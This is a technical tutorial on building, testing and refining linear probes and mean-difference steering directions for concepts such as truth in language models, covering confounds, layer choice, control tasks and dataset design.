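# Linear probes for concept directions in neural networks: building, testing and refining them

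## What a concept direction is and the two uses it is put to

A concept direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept, such as "true" or "positive in tone", inside a neural network. A network computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it processes an input. For many concepts, these numbers shift in roughly the same way whenever the concept is present, and the concept direction is an estimate of that shift. Researchers use it to detect from the intermediate numbers whether the concept is present, and to change those numbers so that the output changes too. Most recent work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and one of the best-studied concepts is the truth of short factual statements.

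### Activations and the residual stream

Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." A language model first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each of these vectors then passes through a stack of layers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, use this very sentence as an example and write the work of one layer as two additions to the vector x of a token:

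x̃ = x + Attn(x of this token and of all earlier tokens)

x for the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts x into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

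Both lines add to x rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between all the layers. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation means the residual stream at one layer and one token. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 activations for the full stop after "Paris", and another 40 for "Tower".

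The choice of token matters because attention at each token covers only that token and the ones before it. At "Tower" the model has not yet processed "Paris", so no activation there can depend on whether the sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where the model represents truth. They copied single activations from a run on a true statement about a city into a run on a false one, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that moved it included those over the statement's last word and the punctuation mark after it.

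### Reading: the linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest classifier that can work on an activation h. It has one weight for each entry of h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w·h is the dot product: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. A positive score means "true", a negative one "false", so the number −b acts as the threshold for w·h. The restriction to a weighted sum is deliberate. A more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself from raw material in the activation, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

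A concept is linearly represented, in the reading sense, when some probe of this form predicts it correctly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept, the set of inputs and an acceptable error. They give the example of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The first probes did worse because they targeted the wrong concept, even though the network already contained the board information.

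### Changing: steering and directional ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction r to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + a·r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r, where r has length 1:

h → h − r(r·h)

For a two-dimensional example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so r·h = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives h + 3r = (3.8, 3.4), whose dot product with r is 5. Ablation gives h − 2r = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is 0, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged.

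Yu and colleagues apply these operations to a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to a statement. If r represents truth, adding it while the model processes a false statement should change the answer from "No" to "Yes", and ablating it while the model processes a true one, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", should do the reverse. They add the vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

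The probe's w and the steering vector r are lists of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects. Suppose someone records the first entry of every activation in smaller units, so that its values come out ten times larger. A steering vector then needs a first entry ten times larger to make the same move, whereas a probe needs a first weight ten times smaller to give the same score. The two transform alike under rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, but not under stretching. Using one vector for both jobs therefore assumes a particular way of measuring length and angle in activation space, an assumption papers seldom state.

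The gap also has practical consequences. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of the model Gemma-2-2B feed a probe's score and which feed the next token, then deleted the features that fed only one of the two. For toxicity, deleting the features that fed only the score cut its average from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the score almost unchanged. The token change was expected because of how the features were picked, so the more informative result is how little each deletion affected the other quantity.

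The probe's score and the model's output were harder to separate for truth. Deleting the truth probe's own features lowered its score from about 42 to 30 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases, but most of the score came from features that affected both. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the same deletion did not change the truth score. A good truth probe is therefore some reason to expect a good steering vector, but only a test on the output can show whether the vector steers well.

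### Three measures

AUROC measures how well a direction works for reading a concept. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements if its threshold is badly placed.

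Cross-entropy measures how far a model or a probe is from giving the wanted answer. For a single answer, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the wanted answer. If the wanted answer is "Yes", the cross-entropy is 0.11 when "Yes" gets 90% and 2.30 when it gets 10%. Training lowers this number.

KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions, such as a model's next-token probabilities before and after steering. If the model gave "Yes" 90% and "No" 10% before steering, and gives 80% and 20% after, the divergence is 0.04 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it gives 50% to each after steering, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, so the measure is well suited to checking for side effects. Steering with a truth direction should keep the divergence close to zero on inputs unrelated to truth.

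### A brief history

The idea that a difference between vectors can carry meaning became prominent in 2013 with word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern was inconsistent, though. Lee and colleagues point out that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

Classifiers on hidden layers spread at about the same time. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell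 almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, although the network was not trained to make its middle layers linearly readable. Alain and Bengio also found that, in a small network for handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe does not prove that the network learned the concept.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the second use in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate, say, pictures of striped things from random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary the "concept activation vector". Then they computed how fast the network's score for "zebra" would rise as the activation moved along that vector, which amounts to steering with a vanishingly small a. They measured how much stripes mattered by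 the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise. Because any set of random pictures also yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discarded concepts with inconsistent results.

In 2023, several groups trained probes on language models to separate true statements from false ones, and critics soon showed that some of these probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by building datasets of simple statements and their negations. In their experiments, intervening with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements usually changed the model's answers more than intervening with the weights of a trained classifier.

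Nguyen and Leng (2025) report in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that subtracting activations was the most common way to get a steering vector by 2025. Vectors trained by gradient descent go back at least to 2022, but the training target changed in 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues, working on refusal, trained directions through the frozen model to have a chosen effect on its output and little effect on anything else. Yu and colleagues applied the method to truth.

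### The linear representation hypothesis and the main doubt

All of this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its simplest form is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation h as the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. The activation at the end of the Eiffel Tower sentence might then contain one vector for "France", one for "building" and one for "true". If this is right, steering changes one term and leaves the others alone. But on the usual version of the hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, and moving along one will change others a little.

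*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation for why networks represent concepts linearly. It uses a simplified mathematical model to show that predicting the next token and training by gradient descent together favour linear representations. Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

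They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can count as an exception. The strong version looks false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles to solve problems like adding days to a weekday. A circle needs two dimensions, because on a line the first and last days of the week would be far apart. The representation is still linear in a looser sense, because the circle lies in a plane.

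*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) makes it less clear how much this matters for single directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days behave like seven separate states placed around a circle, with no meaningful states between them. Time of day, which might be expected to fill the gaps, varied almost entirely at right angles to the plane of the circle. Steering at right angles to that plane changed the model's predicted hour, while steering around the circle did not. The days still lie in a plane, but an ordinary direction remains useful.

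The direction that separates true from false statements may differ between kinds of statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for statements about cities is at first opposite to the direction for their negations, then becomes roughly perpendicular to it, and aligns with it only in later layers. A "truth direction" is therefore always specific to a model, a layer and a range of statements.

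### The order of the work

To find a direction for truth, a researcher starts with two sets of statements that differ, as far as possible, only in being true or false. The researcher runs the model on them, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. A trained classifier gives a second direction for comparison. The next step is to test both directions by steering and ablation on new statements, while checking for side effects. Reading the concept from activations is no substitute for this test. If the effect is too weak or too disruptive, gradient descent through the frozen model can refine the direction, but the refined version must improve on the plain difference of averages by enough to justify the extra computation. The researcher can then search for other directions that move the same concept.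 Finally, controls such as random directions, fresh data and repeated runs show whether the results are reliable.

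## Preparing contrasting examples and recording activations

A direction computed from two sets of examples picks up every consistent difference between them, including unintended ones. The researcher therefore determines early on what a "truth direction" captures, by choosing which statements to write, which layer and token to record, and which statements to set aside for testing.

### Sources of contrasting examples

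The simplest way to produce contrasting examples is to fill in a template from a database. Marks and Tegmark made their cities dataset by filling in "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a public list of places, with one true and one false statement for each city. They kept only cities with more than 500,000 people, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. For a second dataset, on Spanish words and their English meanings, a Spanish speaker deleted by hand the words with several acceptable translations. Marks and Tegmark wanted to test facts that the models had almost certainly learned, so that a probe would not fail simply because the model lacked the relevant fact.

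Matched pairs give tighter control. In an Alignment Forum post on finding concept directions, Fabien used pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", which differ only in gender. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the two phrases share. Fabien points out that only some concepts allow such pairs, and that truth is difficult because making a true statement about Paris false means changing a word, so the pair also differs in that word.

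Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, kept the text identical and put the contrast in the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B processed the same unfinished fact ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as") after an instruction describing the model as either honest or deceptive. They used activations only from the unfinished fact, because the instruction contains the label in plain words. As a result, these pairs contrast an intention to deceive with an intention to be honest, rather than a false statement with a true one.

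When researchers have no paired examples, they sometimes subtract the average activations for one collection of text from those for another, unrelated collection. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) warn in *Causal-Steer* that the resulting direction also captures any difference in subject matter between the two.

The labels can also come from the model. Yu and colleagues used its "Yes" and "No" answers as labels, which record the model's judgement rather than the fact. On their simple statements, the two almost always agreed.

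### How a confound enters

A language model is trained to predict text, so its activations probably partly reflect how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, at 0.85 in the cities set and 0.95 for translations. Suppose truth adds a vector u to the activation and each unit of log probability adds a vector v. If the true statements average two units higher in log probability than the false ones, the difference between the mean activations of the two groups is u + 2v. A probe built on this difference could classify statements about new cities well using only the v component.

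Negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country, although France makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability for negated city statements was −0.63. If the gap in log probability between true and false statements is −2, the negated set gives u − 2v, and averaging this with u + 2v from the original set leaves u. Real gaps won't cancel exactly, so some of v usually remains.

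Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text unrelated to facts, where the last token was either the most likely or the hundredth most likely according to the model. These probes classified translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. Testing only on translations would not have revealed that the probes were detecting probability rather than truth.

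Bürger and colleagues gave the general pattern a formula in 2024. It writes the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for its set of statements, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. True minus false is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Averaging the two cancels t_P and leaves the general truth direction t_G. The vector t_P does not mark the word "not", which appears in true and false negated statements alike. It stands for any feature whose link with truth reverses under negation, such as the close association between "Paris" and "France". The word "not" becomes a confound of its own only when negated statements are more common on one side.

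How much this matters depends on the layer, as it did in LLaMA-2-13B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

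*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the same step from affirmative to negated statements on six topics, hypothesizing that failures are due more to the model than to the probe. However, it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

Single words can also give the answer away. If the list has many Chinese cities and the false countries are spread evenly, a statement ending in "China" is probably true. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country with the frequency it had among the true statements. Writing four versions of every fact goes further:

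- The city of Paris is in France. (true)
- The city of Paris is in Australia. (false)
- The city of Paris is not in Australia. (true)
- The city of Paris is not in France. (false)

"Paris", "France", "Australia" and "not" now each appear equally often in true and false statements, so no weighted count of words can separate the true statements from the false ones.

Asking the model whether a statement is correct adds another confound, because "true" and "about to answer Yes" are then the same label on every example the model gets right. A similar overlap arose in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), where training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for reporting a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A final-layer probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It behaved like a probe for the answer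 the model was supposed to give. A probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. This second probe also had about twice as many examples, so removing the overlap may not account for the whole improvement. A truth dataset can separate the two labels by asking "Is this statement false?" in half of the prompts, or by drawing new answer letters each time, as Jayabahu did.

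### Choosing the token

For a bare statement, researchers usually record activations at the full stop, because it comes after everything else and is the same token in every example. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false. But the full stop is not always enough. In LLaMA-2-70B, copying activations between runs showed that it carried the relevant information for statements about cities but not for translations. Recording activations at both the last word and the full stop takes little extra work.

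In longer texts, activations can be pooled, or averaged over many tokens. Bajwa and Poesio compared pooling with using only the last token. For detecting conversations with serious consequences, probes that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on new data, compared with 0.69 for the last token, because the evidence was spread through the conversation. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the last token did best, at 0.88, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, whose signal was diluted by averaging. Bajwa and Poesio also excluded the markers that chat models use to separate turns, which in one training set made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes.

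Averaging activations over the generated tokens can matter more than any other part of the method when the aim is to change a whole style of writing. When Wang, Yao and Chen steered a model towards more difficult explanations, the difficulty score was 8.42 with averaging and 4.26 without it.

The wording around the statement has to stay fixed too. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probe directions for the two versions were almost at right angles in some layers. Different phrasings of the question gave similar directions, so the large shift came from including a question.

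### Choosing the layer

In the layer sweep by Poulis and colleagues, probes for the truth of single facts, negations and pairs of facts were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and counting needed later ones. But the earliest layer with a high score is a poor choice, because the early probes reversed on negations. Fabien similarly found that in GPT-J, a direction for fact versus lie worked on unseen examples only when taken from the middle of the network.

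To change models' answers, Yu and colleagues trained a separate direction at every layer for each of the last five tokens, using models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. The share of answers that flipped rose steeply at 60–75% of the network's depth and dropped in the last layers. Directions trained at the final token had the strongest effect.

Other studies found the useful layers earlier in the network. Marks and Tegmark took their direction for LLaMA-2-13B from layer 15 of 40, and Bajwa and Poesio had the most success at layers 11–15 of 32 for deception and 6–10 for sycophancy. A difference in set-up may explain much of this. Yu and colleagues changed the activations at every token, including the one that produced the answer. The other two teams changed them only in the statement or transcript, and the model answered further on in the prompt, so later layers still had to carry the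 change to that point. The 60–75% range is therefore a sensible starting point only for experiments with a set-up like Yu and colleagues'.

The best layer for reading a concept is not necessarily the best layer for changing it. Bajwa and Poesio's probes read sycophancy best at layer 19, well after the layers where steering worked. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe had 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not show that steering had its largest effect at layer 5.

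In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared layers for reading and steering emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Their probes did best at the last layer, but steering towards joy there raised the measured probability of joy in the output by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. This sevenfold difference is a fairer comparison than their headline 26-fold figure, which compares steering at four layers at once against steering at one. The sevenfold figure comes from only 30 prompts, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero, though a larger sweep gave a similar effect of 0.19.

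The likely reason is that a probe only needs the information to be present, while steering also needs later layers that will act on the changed activation. When Wang and colleagues converted each layer's activation directly into scores for the next token, the emotion word typically entered the top 50 at layer 23, so steering at the last layer came too late. They then tried to predict the best steering layer from a probe's accuracy and the number of layers remaining. With two thresholds fitted to each model, the prediction was exact for one model, one layer off for another and nine layers off for the third, so the explanation is still incomplete.

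The gap between the best layers for probing and for steering does not appear in every model either. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in many tokens over repeated passes. In one model, probes worked best at layer 8 and steering worked best at layers 5–7, but in another, steering worked best at the layers where probes also did well.

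Testing every layer by steering is slow. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search using only recorded activations. At each layer, the method takes the difference between the two activations in every contrasting pair, then averages the cosine similarity between these differences. A high average means that the differences point in similar directions. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with a high average at the final prompt token, and using this to guide the search cut the number of trials by about 40%.

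### Why a probe can fit its training set perfectly

Poulis and colleagues trained their probe for simple city statements on 1,116 labelled examples. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe had more adjustable weights than examples.

For example, suppose two statements have the two-dimensional activations (1, 2) and (2, 1). The weights (−1, 1) give them scores of 1 and −1, and the weights (1, −1) give them scores of −1 and 1, so a probe can be fitted to label either statement true. In general, fitting a probe to chosen scores for n activations means solving n linear equations in d unknown weights, one for each dimension. If n is no larger than d, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any set of labels, including random ones.

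*RAPTOR* (2026) checked six datasets at 28 layers each and found the training set perfectly separable in 152 of the 168 cases, including 26 of the 28 layers for the cities dataset. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth. The difference between the class means has no weights to fit to individual examples, but it is also noisy when the sample is small.

Only test results on held-out statements are informative, and the split has to keep related statements together. If "Paris is in France" is in the training set and "Paris is not in Australia" is in the test set, a probe that has memorised "Paris means true" will classify the test statement correctly. If the test statement is "Paris is in Australia", the same probe will get it wrong. Either way the score is distorted, so all versions of one fact should be on the same side of the split. Bajwa and Poesio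 kept their pairs together in this way.

Some topics should be left out of the training data entirely, because new facts about a topic the probe was trained on are still an easy test. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts in the training format, but at most 0.71 on role-played scenarios in a different format.

Choosing a layer and token position also requires separate data. Trying 32 layers and five token positions gives 160 candidate probes. If their answers were independent random guesses on 100 true-or-false test statements, the best probe would get about 63% right. Probes on neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the effect, but the best probe's score on the statements used to choose it is still too high.

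### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label every time the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

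A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo, since it could learn almost any labelling of words. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

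*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a lookup table solves the control task without any learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the model under study had random weights. The score therefore depends on both the probe and how easily the word can be identified from the activations.

Recent studies often use a simpler control, training the same probe on shuffled labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models. Accuracy on held-out examples stayed below 54% at every layer, while the real labels reached at least 99%. This control is a good test for leaks between training and test data. It cannot reveal a confound such as sentence probability, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with the confound as well as with truth. *Excess Separability* (2026)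 therefore recommends also building the strongest possible classifier from surface differences between the two sets, such as word counts, sentence length and log probability. If this classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's score does not show that the model represents truth.

### A plan for a truth dataset

*Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction in Qwen3-32B on four sets of 354 statements, covering cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The AUROC was 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements, and between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. The plan below follows this design and adds separate data for choosing the layer and for a final test. Every fact appears in the four versions shown earlier for Paris, so half the statements in each part of the data are true and half are false.

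| Purpose | Topics | Facts | True / false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing directions | Cities, translations | 150 per topic | 600 / 600 |
| Choosing layer and token | Cities and translations (new facts), chemical symbols | 40 per topic | 240 / 240 |
| Final test, familiar topics | Cities and translations (new facts) | 50 per topic | 200 / 200 |
| Final test, new topics | Animal classes, number comparisons | 50 per topic | 200 / 200 |

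The 1,200 statements used to compute directions are still far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so a trained probe will probably fit them perfectly. On each final test of 400 statements, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points if the statements were independent. Because the four versions of a fact are not independent, error bars should be computed by resampling whole facts, keeping each fact's versions together.

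Three controls go with it:

- Shuffle the labels used for computing directions, then repeat everything, including the choice of layer. The AUROC on the final test should be close to 0.5.
- Train a classifier on the words, the length and the log probability of each statement, and report its score beside the probe's.
- Give each city a random label, train on two of its versions and test on the other two. A high score shows how easily the probe can recognise cities and memorise labels for them.

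For every statement, the researcher records the activations after each layer at the last word and at the full stop. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the activations for the full set of statements take up about 1.3 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The researcher also records each statement's exact prompt, topic, underlying fact and log probability, whether it is negated, and, from a separate run, the model's answer on whether it is true. The researcher should report scores separately for affirmative and negated statements, since a single average can hide a probe's failure on one of the two groups.

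It is better to keep and flag the statements that the model labels incorrectly than to delete them, because they are the only ones whose actual truth value differs from the model's label.

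## Computing the mean-difference direction and why it is the baseline

The simplest way to turn the recorded activations into a direction takes two averages and a subtraction. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ the average activation of the false ones, at the same layer and token. The mean-difference direction is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

For the dataset planned above, each average runs over 600 lists of 4,096 numbers.

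### Threshold, length and names

To use Δμ as a probe, the researcher places the threshold at the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = Δμ·(h − m), where m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

This is the usual w·h + b, with w = Δμ and b = −Δμ·m. The midpoint m works well when the two classes are equally common and equally spread out. It can fail on a new topic, because a change of subject may shift the activations of true and false statements alike. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by centring their data (subtracting the average activation) before scoring. Centring on a new topic requires a batch of statements with a known balance of true and false.

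For steering, the length of the vector matters too. Adding Δμ moves the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones, so a = 1 is a natural strength. Directional ablation needs the unit vector r = Δμ/|Δμ|. If r is used for steering, a is the length of the added vector. Activation lengths differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report typical lengths of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so they set the steering strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

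The vector has several names. Marks and Tegmark call it the mass-mean direction. Other papers call it "difference-in-means", which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) shorten to DiffMean in *AXBENCH*. Contrastive activation addition, a steering method from 2024, adds the same vector up to a scale factor. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write it as the "mean of differences" between matched pairs, which is the same vector because averaging h₁ − h₀ over all pairs gives the average of h₁ minus the average of h₀.

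A similar-looking method, which gives a different vector, finds the direction along which the differences between matched pairs vary most, their first principal component. Im and Li point out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector perfectly, but the principal component is undefined because the differences don't vary.

### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries, with the true statements averaging (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Then Δμ = (2, 0) and the midpoint is (0, 0). Individual statements scatter around their class average for two reasons. There is random noise of variance 0.25 in every direction. There is also a nuisance feature, say how famous the city is, which moves activations back and forth along (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4. If true and false statements mention famous cities equally often, this feature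 leaves both averages where they are. The covariance matrix within each class is

0.25·[[1, 0], [0, 1]] + 4·[[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[1.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]]

The entries 1.69 and 2.81 are the variances of the first and second coordinates, and 1.92 measures how far the two vary together.

The probe's score is twice the first coordinate, and doubling every score doesn't change their ranking, so the first coordinate is enough. It averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of √1.69 = 1.3 in each class. The averages therefore lie d′ = 2/1.3 = 1.54 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution,

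AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 comes from comparing two random scores, whose difference has twice the variance of one. Here the AUROC is Φ(1.09), or about 0.86, and the midpoint threshold classifies 78% of statements correctly.

Without the nuisance feature, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the AUROC 0.998. So a feature unrelated to truth can make the probe much worse even when Δμ is exactly right. The covariance-adjusted direction separates the classes better by tilting away from (0.6, 0.8). A confound such as sentence probability instead shifts the class averages, which changes the direction of Δμ itself.

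Real activations can behave the same way. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best covariance-adjusted directions.

### How stable the estimate is

Δμ is an estimate because the averages come from a finite sample. With 600 independent statements per class, the two coordinates in the example would have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.10, which puts the direction off by roughly three degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, many small errors add up and can make the angle much larger. A simple check is to split the data in half, compute Δμ on each half and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

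Mean differences computed from separate halves of the data can agree much more closely than trained weights do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared the two methods over twenty splits of the topics. On English text, with last-token activations from one model, agreement between halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic probe weights. But averaging cannot make up for poor data. On Yoruba text in the same study, agreement was 0.105 for mean differences and −0.016 for probe weights, so neither method found a stable direction.

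### The worst-case argument

In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gave a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference even if a trained classifier can detect truth more accurately. The argument assumes that the researcher doesn't know how the rest of the model extracts information about truth from an activation, and wants an edit that will push the model in the right direction however it does so.

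Suppose the model's own readout is linear:

η(h) = β·h + α

with unknown β and α. It may track something slightly different from the researcher's labels, such as "widely believed". The only requirement is that η predicts the labels better than a constant guess, which gives every statement the same score. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best constant guess is 50% each time, for a cross-entropy of 0.69.

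The loss that measures "better" must be monotone and convex. Monotone means that raising a score never increases the loss on a true statement and never reduces it on a false one. Convex means that the loss at the average of several scores is no higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy has both properties.

Under these assumptions, β·Δμ must be positive. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

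1. The dot product β·Δμ equals the average of η over true statements minus its average over false ones. Suppose this is zero or negative.
2. Replace every statement's score by the average for its class. By convexity, the loss does not rise.
3. The average for true statements is now at or below the overall average, and the one for false statements is at or above it. Move both to the overall average. This raises the scores of true statements and lowers those of false ones, or leaves them alone, so by monotonicity the loss again does not rise.
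4. Every statement now has the same score, which makes this a constant guess. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as η, contrary to the requirement.

Conversely, if β·Δμ is positive, then scaling β by a suitable positive number and choosing the right α gives a predictor that beats every constant. The possible readout directions are therefore exactly those less than 90 degrees from Δμ, and we cannot narrow them down further from the labels alone.

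An edit h → h + a·u, where u has length 1 and a is positive, changes the readout by a·(β·u). If β were known, the best u would point along β. Since β is unknown, the researcher can choose the u with the best worst case, which is the direction of the mean difference Δμ. An edit along Δμ produces a positive change for every possible readout. Any other u moves some possible readout the wrong way. In the two-dimensional example, Δμ points along (1, 0), and u = (0.71, 0.71) is 45 degrees from it. A readout with β = (1, −3) is possible, because β·Δμ = 2, but β·u is about −1.4, so editing along this u would make the model treat statements as less true.

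This result also fits Yao and colleagues' observation that probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of units. β changes as a probe does and Δμ changes as a steering vector does, so β·Δμ stays the same. The guarantee for steering therefore doesn't depend on how one measures lengths in activation space, although using Δμ as a probe does.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change. A readout along (0.01, 5) is also possible, and an edit of length 1 along Δμ changes it by only 0.01. The effect can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem gives no reason to expect steering to be strong enough to flip an answer.

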